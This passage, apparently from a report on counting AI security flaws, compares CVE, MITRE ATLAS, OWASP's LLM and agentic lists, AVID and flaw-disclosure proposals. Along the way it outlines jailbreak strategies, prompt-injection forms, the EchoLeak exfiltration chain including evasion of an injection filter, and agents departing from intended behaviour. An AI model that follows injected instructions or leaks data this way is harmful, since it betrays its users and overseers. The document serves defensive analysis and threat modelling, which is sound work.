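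Many flaws in AI products reach the CVE list slowly or not at all. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) studied applications built on System One models, a new type of model that returns a choice, a score or a probability instead of free text. A program might use one to decide whether to run a command or send a request to a human. The first publicly available System One model, TypeSafe AI's Jev, came out on September 15, 2026.

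Li and colleagues searched GitHub for applications that used these models between that date and November 26. They looked for security advisories and reports in each project's issue tracker. They kept a report only if it showed a concrete weakness in code that was connected with the model and that the developers had merged or released. After removing duplicates, they had 1,359 vulnerabilities in 523 applications. They also searched the CVE list and found no matching records, which they thought might be because so little time had passed.

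Most of the flaws were in how applications used the models. When a user asked one smart-home program to lock the front door, the model correctly chose the option whose description included locking, but the program translated that option into a command to unlock the door. Other programs went ahead with risky actions when the model failed to answer. Only 35 of the 1,359 vulnerabilities, or 2.6%, were mainly failures to separate trusted instructions or evidence from untrusted text.

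These figures fit the CVE working group's view that most issues are in applications, but they aren't an independent test of it. Li and colleagues studied applications, so they would have missed a flaw that existed only in a model and wasn't reported in any of these projects.

Few of the vulnerabilities came with a CWE number. Li and colleagues therefore assigned the numbers themselves, following MITRE's guidance on root causes, and left the field empty when they had too little information. They ended up with 135 different CWE entries, but decided not to use them as their main unit, for four reasons:

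- Some entries were too broad. Incorrect Authorization (CWE-863) covered a program whose list of pre-approved commands was so generous that it skipped the model's check. It also covered a program that accepted the model's verdict where a human was supposed to approve.
- Others were too narrow. A program that didn't check whether the model's answer was of the right type got CWE-1287, while one that didn't check whether the probabilities added up to one got CWE-1288. Both had failed to validate the model's response.
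- Some entries overlapped. Storing secrets unencrypted in a file (CWE-313) is a special case of storing them unencrypted anywhere (CWE-312).
- Some reports contained too little information about the cause to support any CWE entry.

They instead sorted the vulnerabilities into 17 types, based on what had failed and which security function it affected. Each vulnerability received one main type, so the types add up to 1,359. The most common was sending sensitive data where it shouldn't go, with 202 cases. The same vulnerabilities produce very different totals depending on the unit:

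| What Li and colleagues counted | Total |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 1,359 |
| Applications | 523 |
| CWE entries | 135 |
| Root causes | 34 |
| Vulnerability types | 17 |
| Stages of the application's workflow | 5 |
| Security functions | 4 |
| CVE Records | 0 |

Using more general or more specific CWE entries would not resolve both of the first two reasons for rejecting CWE. More general entries would merge the two validation failures but make the authorization problem worse, and more specific entries would do the reverse. A custom list avoids this, and developers of these applications probably learn more from it than they would from 135 scattered CWE entries. But nobody can compare its 17 types with the weaknesses in other software, except to some extent through the CWE numbers that Li and colleagues kept as extra labels.

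Without CVE Records, people who use these programs can't look up the flaws by CVE ID, as they could with the GitLab cases. Developers had started work on 1,089 of the vulnerabilities, but 198 of those were still exploitable afterward, even in a properly configured program. Another 270 showed no sign of repair, which leaves 468, or about a third of the total, without an effective fix. Some developers closed reports without any verified repair, so a count of closed reports would overstate the progress.

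Proper CVE coverage would not necessarily produce 1,359 IDs. Li and colleagues removed duplicates but don't describe using CVE's fixability test. They also warn that many applications rely on the same development kits, libraries and code examples. A flaw in a shared library would get one ID, however many applications contain that library.

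## Attack techniques in MITRE ATLAS and risk categories in the OWASP lists

Li and colleagues made their own list of types because CWE entries fitted AI applications badly. MITRE and OWASP had already built catalogs for AI. The main unit in MITRE ATLAS is the attack technique, a way for an attacker to reach a goal. The OWASP lists use risk categories, broad headings that help people decide what to work on first. Neither a technique nor a risk category belongs to a particular product, so when a company fixes a flaw, no entry is removed from either catalog.

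### Tactics, techniques and case studies

ATLAS grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft, MITRE and several other organizations published in October 2020. Its model was ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of how attackers behave in ordinary computer networks. MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021) describes the techniques in the two catalogs as complementary. ATLAS has five main kinds of entry:

- A *tactic* is what an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system (Initial Access) or getting data out of it (Exfiltration).
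- A *technique* is a way of achieving that.
- A *sub-technique* is a narrower form of a technique.
- A *mitigation* is a defense, such as logging what people type into a model so that staff can spot unsafe prompts.
- A *case study* is an account of one attack or demonstration, broken into steps that MITRE links to techniques.

In version 2026.07 of the ATLAS data, MITRE (2026) defines 16 tactics, 14 of which have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which ranges from using a product that contains the model to knowing the model's internals, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a stand-in for the target model.

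The ATLAS catalog has grown a lot since its early days. The figures below come from MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) release notes and *Updates* (2025) and, for November 2025, from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's changelog.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
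| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |

The number of tactics is the same in the first and last rows, but four of today's tactics date from 2023 or later. ATT&CK is still much larger. Its section on company networks alone had 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

ATLAS gained 18 techniques between September and November 2025, an increase of 27%. The total depends heavily on who is writing techniques up, so this almost certainly doesn't mean that attackers became 27% more inventive. The September release, for example, added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques, most of them about AI agents, which MITRE developed with the security company Zenity. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a larger project in which 16 companies, including several banks, helped MITRE add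 more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE has also made it easier for outsiders to propose entries and now releases updates monthly.

### Which techniques get in

Since September 2025, MITRE has given each technique one of three maturity levels, based on the evidence that it works. A *feasible* technique has worked in research. A *demonstrated* technique has worked in a realistic setting, such as a test in which a company hired people to attack its own AI system. A *realized* technique has been used in a real, malicious attack.

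The lowest level is in effect the entry requirement, so someone must have shown that a technique works, but no attacker needs to have used it. ATT&CK has a different emphasis, and MITRE (2026) describes it as "grounded in real-world observations". The looser standard makes sense for a young field, because defenders who waited for real attacks would be warned late. It also means that the 84 techniques include some that criminals have not used against AI systems.

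Counting only the realized techniques would come closer, but the result would depend on whether one counted techniques or sub-techniques. For example, MITRE rates Acquire Public AI Artifacts, which covers collecting published models and data for use in an attack, as realized. But it rates the sub-technique for collecting datasets as only demonstrated.

A technique doesn't require a vulnerability either. The first entry in the catalog, Search Open Technical Databases, covers reading research papers and blogs to find out how an organization uses AI. If the hotel company's engineers write a post about the model behind Booking's assistant, an attacker can use this technique by reading it. That involves no flaw in Booking, so a CNA would have nothing to assign a CVE ID to.

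### One technique for all jailbreaks

ATLAS has a single entry for jailbreaks, *LLM Jailbreak* (AML.T0054). It lists nine common strategies for writing jailbreak prompts, including asking the model to play a character, putting the forbidden material in a story, encoding the request, and starting with innocent questions before gradually escalating. The entry also covers programs that generate jailbreaks automatically, some of which produce nonsense strings.

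It even covers attackers who edit a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that it stops refusing. That goes beyond the usual meaning of the word, because the attacker changes the model and doesn't need a special input. The testers in the first section, who collected 300 prompts for a napalm recipe, would have used only one ATLAS technique, even if they had also retrained a copy of the model to answer the plain request.

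Even this one technique can be counted twice, because PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS entries, lists it under two tactics, Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation. CWE similarly lists one weakness in several categories.

Prompt injection also has one entry, AML.T0051, which MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* divides into three forms. In the *direct* form, the attacker types the instructions. MITRE's *Indirect* describes the *indirect* form, in which the model picks up the instructions from another source, such as a website. The email to Booking's assistant is an example. In the *triggered* form, which MITRE added in September 2025, a user's action or a system event sets off the instructions.

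Willison separates prompt injection from jailbreaking by what the attacker targets, but the ATLAS entries for the two overlap. MITRE's *Direct* type of prompt injection includes users who inject prompts to make a model generate harmful content, which is also the aim of many jailbreaks. An analyst could reasonably assign the napalm story either code or both.

Other catalogs divide the same attacks much more finely. *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods*, a poster from the security company CrowdStrike, names more than 185 techniques. Prompt injection therefore counts as one technique, three sub-techniques or more than 185 techniques, depending on the catalog. One entry may be enough for a manager deciding whether the company has to worry about prompt injection, but a tester who has to write the attacks would probably prefer the longer list.

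### What a case study counts

ATLAS comes closest to counting particular events in its case studies, but many of these aren't incidents in the ordinary sense because they had no victim. In February 2026, for example, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed how hidden instructions in a web page could give an attacker control of the AI agent OpenClaw. PromptRiskDB reproduces the ATLAS case study of this demonstration with the label "exercise".

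Each ATLAS case study describes an attack, so case studies don't correspond one-to-one with vulnerabilities. An attack that requires three separate flaws would make one case study and three CVE IDs. If two attackers exploit the same flaw in different ways, their attacks could become two case studies that share a CVE ID. A case study about stolen passwords might involve no CVE ID. MITRE also chooses which attacks to write up, so the 42 case studies don't show how often people attack AI systems.

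Researchers have sometimes cited ATLAS as a source of vulnerability statistics. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) mentions an analysis of 500 attacks in a "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset", which found that 53.6% targeted vulnerabilities in models. ATLAS had only 42 case studies in November 2025, so that percentage can't describe ATLAS's own cases. The paper's own survey lists ATLAS among sources about adversaries, separate from sources about vulnerabilities, which seems right.

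### How OWASP chose its ten risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, published its first Top 10 for LLM applications in 2023. OWASP (2024) describes the Top 10 project as a community effort to highlight and address security issues specific to AI applications. Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10 project, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical at the time.

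For the 2025 edition, released in November 2024, contributors brainstormed, voted, and used feedback from professionals who secure such applications, according to OWASP (2024). Wilson's team also ran a survey, in which respondents ranked data privacy first. Wilson told ReversingLabs that many also wanted advice about safety and bias, which security teams had not usually handled. Sensitive information disclosure rose from sixth place to second in that edition. The survey may help explain the rise, but it measured respondents' concerns, not how often applications leaked data.

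OWASP's better-known Top 10 for web applications has a firmer basis. Its categories group CWE entries, and the 2025 edition draws on data covering more than 2.8 million applications, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing AI agents. OWASP can use such data to calculate what share of the applications had a given weakness. The first two LLM lists had no comparable figures.

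### A vote and 7,714 incidents

OWASP added data to the ranking of its LLM list in the third edition, published on August 3, 2026. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Of these, 6,639, or 86%, had enough detail for its classifiers to assign a category. The community vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the records for one-quarter. Wilson's team wanted to prevent one unusual year of data from outweighing the votes of hundreds of practitioners.

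OWASP calls the records incidents, although entries in vulnerability databases normally describe flaws. The records also don't come from a known number of applications, unlike the data from the 2.8 million web applications. They show which problems people reported most often, but nobody knows how many LLM applications had those problems or how many people looked for them.

Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on the data alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells security testing, goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defenses are working.

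Good defenses may partly explain the low count, but the count is weak evidence of them. It would also be low if researchers reported prompt injections privately to AI companies, or if OWASP's classifiers classified them by their results, as CNAs sometimes do. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers were improving their prompt injections faster than models were learning to detect them. If so, good defenses would have to come mainly from the software around the models.

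Misinformation had the opposite result: voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the data, and it finished seventh. OWASP explains that a model's wrong answer used to mislead a reader but can now also trigger an action in another program. The vote and the data may also differ because security specialists don't usually think of a wrong answer as a security problem. A wrong answer wouldn't get a CVE ID unless an attacker could exploit it.

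The published weights don't fully explain the ranking. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the two ranks, with lower scores being better, prompt injection would have scored at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. An entry that came second in both would have scored 2 and ranked above it. Sensitive information disclosure, on which the vote and the data agreed, would probably have taken first place. OWASP presumably combined something other than ranks, such as the number of votes and records for each entry.

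Prompt injection could rank below tenth based on the data only if OWASP had sorted the records into more than ten categories, though the published list has ten.

### Ten places in every edition

The contents of the list have changed more than its length. Respan traces the entries through all three editions. The last column of this table roughly describes what each heading names.

| 2026 entry | Place in 2025 | Place in 2023 | What the heading names |
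|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | An attack |
| 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 6 | A consequence |
| 3. Excessive Agency | 6 | 8 | A cause |
| 4. Supply Chain | 3 | 5 | A source of problems |
| 5. Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 3, as Training Data Poisoning | An attack |
| 6. Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 4, as Model Denial of Service | A missing limit and its cost |
| 7. Misinformation | 9 | 9, as Overreliance | A wrong output |
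| 8. Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | None | A consequence |
| 9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | None | A vulnerable component |
| 10. Improper Output Handling | 5 | 2, as Insecure Output Handling | A weakness |

These headings are different kinds of thing, so one event can easily belong under several. For example, a poisoned model (5) from an outside supplier (4) might reveal customers' data (2). Only a few entries resemble CWE entries. One is Improper Output Handling, which covers passing a model's output to another program without checking it. CWE-1426 describes the same mistake.

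Excessive Agency is a cause: an AI system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. It is hard to count because people disagree about how much a system needs. Larry Maccherone, who runs the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs enough agency to find and repair its own security gaps. Counting by his standard and by OWASP's would give different totals for the same set of products.

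Two entries from the 2023 OWASP list no longer have their own headings in the 2025 edition. OWASP merged Model Theft into Unbounded Consumption, because one way to steal a model is to ask it an enormous number of questions and train a copy on the answers. It split Insecure Plugin Design between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain. *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a glossary entry on the programming site Real Python, says that the 2025 edition "dropped" model theft, but the edition still covers it under Unbounded Consumption.

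In 2026 OWASP placed several new problems in existing categories. It put instructions hidden in images or sound under Prompt Injection, and insecure code written by AI assistants under Improper Output Handling. OWASP reasoned that thin new categories would have fragmented the list for no gain. This is a reasonable way to keep the list short, but because the total stays at ten, it can't be used to measure whether applications have become safer or more dangerous.

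OWASP also reassigns its numbers when it revises the list, so a number is only useful with its year. LLM06 was Sensitive Information Disclosure in 2023, Excessive Agency in 2025 and Unbounded Consumption in 2026. If the hotel company's records show five LLM06 findings in 2025 and none in 2026, the assistant may have just as much excessive agency as before, now recorded under LLM03. A CVE ID stays with the same vulnerability, so companies can track it for years.

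### A separate list for agents

In December 2025 OWASP published another list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, for AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It also has ten entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. They include Agent Goal Hijack, in which an attacker redirects what an agent is trying to do, and Rogue Agents, which covers agents that depart from their intended behavior.

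OWASP separates the lists by the model's role. The LLM list covers models that are components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that can act through tools, keep memory between sessions, and affect other systems. Booking's assistant fits both descriptions because it is a component of Booking and can change reservations. OWASP recognizes that many real cases fit both and advises people to read both lists.

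Claw Times, a news site about AI agents, reports that an OWASP round-up for early 2026 mapped each of eight incidents to both lists, so adding up the labels would give at least 16. In one of the incidents, attackers used Anthropic's Claude and other AI tools to automate parts of a break-in at Mexican government agencies. That is an AI security incident, but using an AI tool for a crime doesn't by itself show that the tool has a vulnerability that would get a CVE number.

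### EchoLeak in both catalogs

EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email, has one CVE ID, although the attack had several steps. Copilot read the email, followed its instructions, and put internal data into the address of a web image in its answer. When the user's program tried to load the image, it sent the data outside the company. One reasonable way to classify these steps is as follows.

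| Step | ATLAS technique | OWASP LLM risk, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot follows instructions in an outsider's email | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Prompt Injection |
| Copilot puts internal data into its answer | LLM Data Leakage | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| The user's program sends out the data while loading an image | LLM Response Rendering | Improper Output Handling |
| **Total** | **3** | **3** |

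The second step fits the ATLAS technique because MITRE's *LLM Data Leakage* includes leaks from data sources that the model can reach. The third step fits the OWASP list better than it used to because, as Invicti notes, Improper Output Handling now explicitly covers programs that automatically load outside resources mentioned in a model's answer. An analyst using the 2025 edition might have listed only two risks for the same flaw.

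Both totals are three only by coincidence. Copilot searched the company's emails and files to find the data, so an analyst could add the ATLAS sub-technique for collecting data from the store of documents a model searches. The email also had to get past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts. MITRE's definition of a jailbreak includes getting around guardrails, so another analyst might add the jailbreak technique too, bringing the ATLAS total to five. An analyst using the OWASP categories might add Excessive Agency if Copilot could read more than it needed to. The obvious heading in OWASP's agentic list is Agent Goal Hijack.

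The ratio of ATLAS techniques to CVE IDs isn't fixed. EchoLeak has one ID and involves three techniques and three OWASP risks. If a researcher found a second flaw with the same three steps in another company's assistant, it would get its own ID, but the two flaws together would still involve those three techniques and three risks. If a researcher then found a new way to get data out of Copilot, MITRE might add a technique even if the underlying flaw already had an ID.

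An appendix to OWASP's 2026 edition links its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and CWE, and gives the version of each so that readers can tell when a link is out of date. A developer who reads about prompt injection can use it to find the related ATLAS techniques. But a link only shows that two entries are related, so it can't be used to convert a count of prompt injection findings into a count of techniques or weaknesses.

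### Threat modeling and awareness

The categories in both catalogs overlap. MITRE built ATLAS to help defenders understand how attackers might target AI systems, and OWASP wrote its list to tell developers and security teams about the most important risks. Overlap can be an advantage for those purposes, though it would be a serious defect in a census of flaws.

Suppose the hotel company uses ATLAS for *threat modeling*, or working out in advance how somebody might attack a product. Its engineers go through the steps of EchoLeak and ask whether the same attack could work on Booking. They already know to limit which bookings the assistant opens. The third step suggests that they could also stop Booking from loading images from unknown addresses. If ATLAS allowed only one technique per attack, the engineers might file EchoLeak under prompt injection and consider only that step, which they can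 do the least to prevent.

OWASP's 2026 edition similarly recommends that developers assume somebody will fool the model and build the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks if that happens. Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection had at first seemed comparable to SQL injection, which careful developers could largely avoid, but that this was wrong. Anyone who accepts that will probably find a list of things that can go wrong around a model more useful than a count of the model's flaws.

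OWASP also tries to keep neighboring entries separate. Misinformation covers incorrect output, Improper Output Handling covers output that another program uses unsafely, and Prompt Injection covers checks on the model's input. These distinctions help developers find the right advice, even though a single attack may involve all three.

The criticism is fairer when people use the lists as scorecards. According to Respan, auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline, although OWASP presents it as awareness and guidance. Respan's product attaches OWASP and ATLAS identifiers to its findings and gives each test a letter grade. The company warns customers to record which edition they used and to mark untested categories as untested. For example, a tester who only chats with Booking's assistant can't check where its model came from or whether somebody poisoned the training data,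 so finding problems in two of OWASP's ten categories doesn't mean the assistant passed the other eight.

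## Reports, vulnerabilities and flaws in AVID and in AI flaw-reporting proposals

Suppose Booking's assistant recommends worse rooms to guests with foreign-sounding names. Nobody has attacked it, so a CNA would have no reason to assign a CVE ID, and ATLAS, which covers deliberate attacks, has no technique for it. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the US nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, is meant to cover such cases. It includes unintentional failures as well as attacks. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have proposed ways to report AI *flaws*, which they define more broadly than CVE defines vulnerabilities.

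### Two kinds of entry

AVID has two kinds of entry, reports and vulnerabilities. According to AVID's *Database*, a report "captures one concrete occurrence with supporting evidence", while a vulnerability "captures a recurring failure mode". At its launch, AVID described a report as one example of a vulnerability, so several reports could belong to the same vulnerability. Each ID shows the year and the kind of entry. For example, AVID-2022-R0001 is a report and AVID-2022-V001 is a vulnerability.

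Anyone can submit a report to AVID. The team reviews it and integrates it "into a new or existing vulnerability", according to AVID's *Community* page. The choice between new and existing determines how many vulnerabilities AVID records, much as a CNA's choice determines the number of CVE IDs. But AVID doesn't appear to have published a test for this choice, such as CVE's test of whether two issues can be fixed independently.

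The AI Incident Database, which collects news reports about harm from AI, also groups its reports by incident. Krawczyk and colleagues cite figures of 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, or about four reports per incident. Incidents are easier to group than flaws because each incident is an event with a date and place. An editor can use these to match two articles about the same car crash, but a model can fail in the same way in any conversation.

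Krawczyk and colleagues also counted 40 vulnerabilities in AVID, all from 2022 and 2023. AVID's list, which has entries up to March 17, 2026, confirms this.

| Year in the ID | Reports | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | 13 |
| 2023 | 3 | 27 |
| 2025 | 25 | 0 |
| 2026 | Numbered up to R0709 | 0 |

The survey's count of ten reports, including only two from 2025, is out of date. The numbering for 2026 skips some values, such as R0201, so the highest number is slightly above the true count.

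AVID made little use of its two levels in the early years, with 40 vulnerabilities but only eight reports from 2022 and 2023. If each report is an example of one vulnerability, at least 32 of those vulnerabilities had no report from those years. The three reports from 2023 each seem to have a matching vulnerability, and two of the pairs share a title. For instance, ChatGPT's failure to follow instructions about word choice is both AVID-2023-R0001 and AVID-2023-V025, so a combined total of reports and vulnerabilities would count it twice.

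In early 2026 AVID rebuilt its database and narrowed its scope to general-purpose AI. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* announced 277 new reports but no new vulnerabilities. For now, AVID will record everything as reports because people in the field haven't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for clear standards for classifying AI-specific weaknesses and fitting them into existing systems.

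The pause seems sensible, since AVID would otherwise have to keep making a decision it has no agreed rule for. But someone who read only AVID's vulnerability entries might think that no new vulnerabilities had appeared in AI systems since 2023.

### What single entries cover

The reports vary widely in scope, as do the older vulnerabilities. The last column of this table gives the closest matching unit in the other registries.

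| AVID entry | What it covers | Closest unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2026-R0010 | Path traversal in the program DB-GPT | A vulnerability |
| 2026-R0077 | Jailbreaking several models with the "Screenplay Deception" tactic | An attack technique |
| 2026-R0158 | One model's evaluation with an automated test called `grandma.Substances` | A test result |
| 2022-V010 | Antisemitic comments by Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 | An incident |
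| 2022-V001 | Gender bias in sentences completed by the model bert-base-uncased | A recurring failure of one model |

The path traversal flaw was already in CVE as CVE-2024-10830. AVID imported it along with 57 other CVE Records at the start of its 2026 list, and later added 34 more for the AI agent OpenClaw. At launch, AVID described its vulnerabilities as "in line with the NIST CVEs", but it now lists these CVE vulnerabilities as reports. Anyone who adds the two databases together will count each of them twice.

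Two of the imported OpenClaw reports, R0241 and R0243, have identical titles about a cross-site scripting flaw but different CVE IDs. The titles don't show whether these are two flaws, one flaw with an incomplete first fix, or an accidental duplicate.

The "Screenplay Deception" report is one of 66 consecutive reports about jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of their titles include the name of a tactic, such as "Fortune Cookie Simulator" or "Spelling Mistakes". Some reports cover several models, while others cover only one, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. A report on several models is hard to reconcile with AVID's definition of a report as one concrete occurrence. These reports are also much narrower than the entries in ATLAS, which has a single technique for all jailbreaks.

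The `grandma.Substances` test comes from garak, a program that scans language models for problems. Its name recalls the grandmother in the napalm story. Each garak test, or *probe*, tries one kind of attack or looks for one kind of bad output. garak's *Reporting hits* explains that users can generate AVID reports automatically. One model, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, has 88 garak reports, all dated February 20, 2026. Fifteen cover different ways of encoding text, including Morse code and Braille. Others cover slurs, bullying and invented software packages.

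These reports don't necessarily show that the model failed. AVID sorts reports into four types by how much quantitative evidence they contain:

- An *issue* is a qualitative judgment based on one sample or a handful.
- An *advisory* is a qualitative judgment based on multiple incidents.
- A *measurement* is a quantitative evaluation with data and a metric.
- A *detection* is a measurement that a threshold or statistical test has marked as critical.

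The scanner reports are measurements. Under these definitions, a model could resist every prompt in a probe and still be the subject of a measurement report. The five reports from 2022, all about bias, are detections, so someone decided that those results were bad enough to matter.

Counting only detections would therefore be closer to counting failures, though the count would depend on the thresholds. AVID's *auxiliary classes*, part of its older documentation, allows either a fixed threshold or a statistical test. If one analyst sets the threshold at slurs in 1% of answers and another sets it at 5%, a model that produces slurs in 3% of its answers has a detection under the first threshold but only a measurement under the second.

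After the first 250 or so numbers, most of the 2026 list appears to be scanner results. A volunteer who ran 88 probes on ten more models could add 880 reports without finding a new kind of failure. Majumdar wants AVID to take in more data from scanners, and AVID has built a tool that drafts a report from a single web address. More reports should make the database more useful for looking up a particular model, but their number will mostly measure how much testing people do.

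AVID's vulnerability entries are inconsistent too. Gender bias in two language models has separate entries, V001 and V002 of 2022, while V003 covers "multiple fairness harms" in a third model. The editors evidently split entries by model but not by type of harm. If they had split by type of harm but not by model, these three entries might have become one for gender bias and several for other harms.

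### Effects and stages of development

AVID sorts entries with its own taxonomy, which its *Taxonomy Library* divides into two views. The effect view is for auditors and has three domains: security, ethics and performance. The lifecycle view is for developers and has six stages, from L01 (business understanding) to L06 (deployment). One entry can therefore be classified both by the type of problem and by the stage at which it arises.

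For example, AVID-2025-R0002 reports that a model for judging whether text is positive or negative gave biased ratings to the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in" followed by the name of a country, such as India or Iraq. Krawczyk and colleagues show that AVID classified the report under ethics, with the subcategories bias and group fairness, and under the deployment stage.

Jailbreaks are harder to place. In the version of the taxonomy that Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce, security includes adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model, and ethics includes toxicity. A jailbreak that produces slurs could reasonably go under both. Anyone who adds up the entries in the three domains may then count it twice, as can happen with CWE categories.

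AVID no longer relies on this taxonomy alone. Users can also sort its reports by ATLAS technique, CVSS severity score, or a taxonomy of their own. A label described in AVID's older documentation may be more useful for counting. It classifies each entry as a CVE entry, an ATLAS case study, an incident, a language model evaluation, or undefined. An analyst could use it to separate imported vulnerabilities from test results before counting either.

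### Flaws as broken promises

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a system in which the unit is the flaw, defined as unexpected model behavior "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". The developer sets out the intent and scope in a *model card*, a public document that describes the model. The intent is what the model is for and how well it should work. The scope sets limits and lists known problems that the developer doesn't plan to fix, or can't fix, within the next year. A tester reporting a flaw has to show that the model fails to meet a commitment in its card.

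Cattell and colleagues considered CVE's definition too narrow because it covers only security. They also pointed out that people expect models to make mistakes. A spam filter will miss some messages, so a report about one of them is of little use, and even thousands may lead only to a small update of the training data. A report that describes an easy way to get any message past the filter is much more valuable. But some outputs are unacceptable even once. Cattell and colleagues therefore don't set a minimum number of failures.

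The tester submits sample inputs along with the outputs that the model should not have produced. A single sample is enough to submit, but the developer can reject a report if the samples are unrepresentative. In one example, Cattell and colleagues imagine a model card for a program that detects malicious files. The card sets a maximum false positive rate of 0.001, meaning that the program should wrongly flag no more than one harmless file in a thousand. If a tester finds 50 such mistakes among 100,000 harmless files, the rate is 0.0005, which is within the limit. If the 50 mistakes come from 10,000 files, the rate is 0.005, five times the limit, and this may be a flaw unless the tester chose files that were especially likely to be wrongly flagged.

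A tester who disagrees with the developer's decision could appeal to an independent panel. Flaws would go on a list called Common Flaws and Exposures, modeled on CVE. The developer would keep the samples and retest them from time to time, because an old problem may return in a later version of the model.

The proposal has no rule for deciding when two reports describe the same flaw. Some promises are so broad that counting each broken promise as one flaw could combine problems the developer might well deal with separately. For example, in another hypothetical model card, the developer promises images that are safe for children, and the model breaks that promise by producing both violent and sexual images. A problem that returns after a year could also count as either the old flaw or a new one.

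The number of flaws also depends on how much the developer promises. Cattell and colleagues note that Mistral released a base model for others to build on, with a sparse model card that makes few promises the model could violate. The card for the model behind the biased film ratings in AVID now lists them as a known bias, so a new report might not qualify as a flaw, although the model still behaves the same way. Similarly, whether a physical attack on a laptop counts as a vulnerability in CVE can depend on what protection the maker built in.

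To limit this problem, Cattell and colleagues suggest a "common use" clause, under which a use becomes part of a general-purpose model's scope if enough people use the model that way, even if the developer never mentioned it. They leave the threshold open, and the number of flaws would depend on it. If 3% of users ask a chatbot for medical advice, bad medical advice could be a flaw at a 2% threshold but not at 5%.

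### 200 reports at DEF CON

A trial of this approach took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes how 495 participants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. It was paired with WildGuard, a second model that filters out harmful requests and answers. The organizers had deliberately made promises in the model card that OLMo couldn't meet.

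Participants submitted 200 reports in two days. A panel judged whether each problem was significant, supported by the evidence, and contrary to the model card. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't make a problem look more common by hiding the attempts that didn't produce it.

The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, most often because the participant had demonstrated a known type of failure once without showing that it was systematic. For example, a security engineer submitted single prompts that got harmful answers. One example would normally be enough to demonstrate a software vulnerability, but one bad answer from a language model may be a rare mistake or a sign of a wider problem.

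During the first day, the panel added $50 prizes for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 prizes for systematic failures. Participants then found that they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the panel stopped paying for single-prompt jailbreaks at the end of the day. The engineer was frustrated but then demonstrated systematic failures. He earned $2,350, including two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus. The remaining $350 is enough for seven $50 prizes.

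The panel paid out $7,400 in total, but we can't tell from that how many flaws it accepted. Apart from the $1,000 bonus, the money could have gone to 12 large prizes and eight small ones, or to ten large and 28 small. McGregor and colleagues recommend that developers concentrate on systematic failures but still reward single examples within limits. That seems a good way to keep testers interested, though a registry would have to list the two separately.

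McGregor and colleagues mention removing duplicates but don't give a rule for it. In some cases CVE's fixability test might have helped. The organizers discovered during the event that they had connected WildGuard to OLMo in an unintended way. When WildGuard flagged a harmful request, OLMo received an instruction to refuse but could still answer. Many of the reports directly or indirectly reflected this setup. If a guaranteed refusal would have prevented 40 of the reported jailbreaks, a CNA could reasonably treat those 40 as one flaw. Jailbreaks in which WildGuard failed to flag the request would need a different fix.

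Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The model card could be read to mean that OLMo was suitable for this, so the panel added a statement that it wasn't. Under the definition of a flaw, this resolved the flaw, even though OLMo would presumably still give the same bad advice.

McGregor and colleagues argue that the warning added to the model card makes harm much less likely among responsible users. They had in mind two incidents in which lawyers submitted court filings that cited cases a chatbot had made up. The warning may help people who read it, but many users never look at a model card. A registry that marked this flaw as fixed should at least record that the developer changed only the documentation.

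### One report for several models

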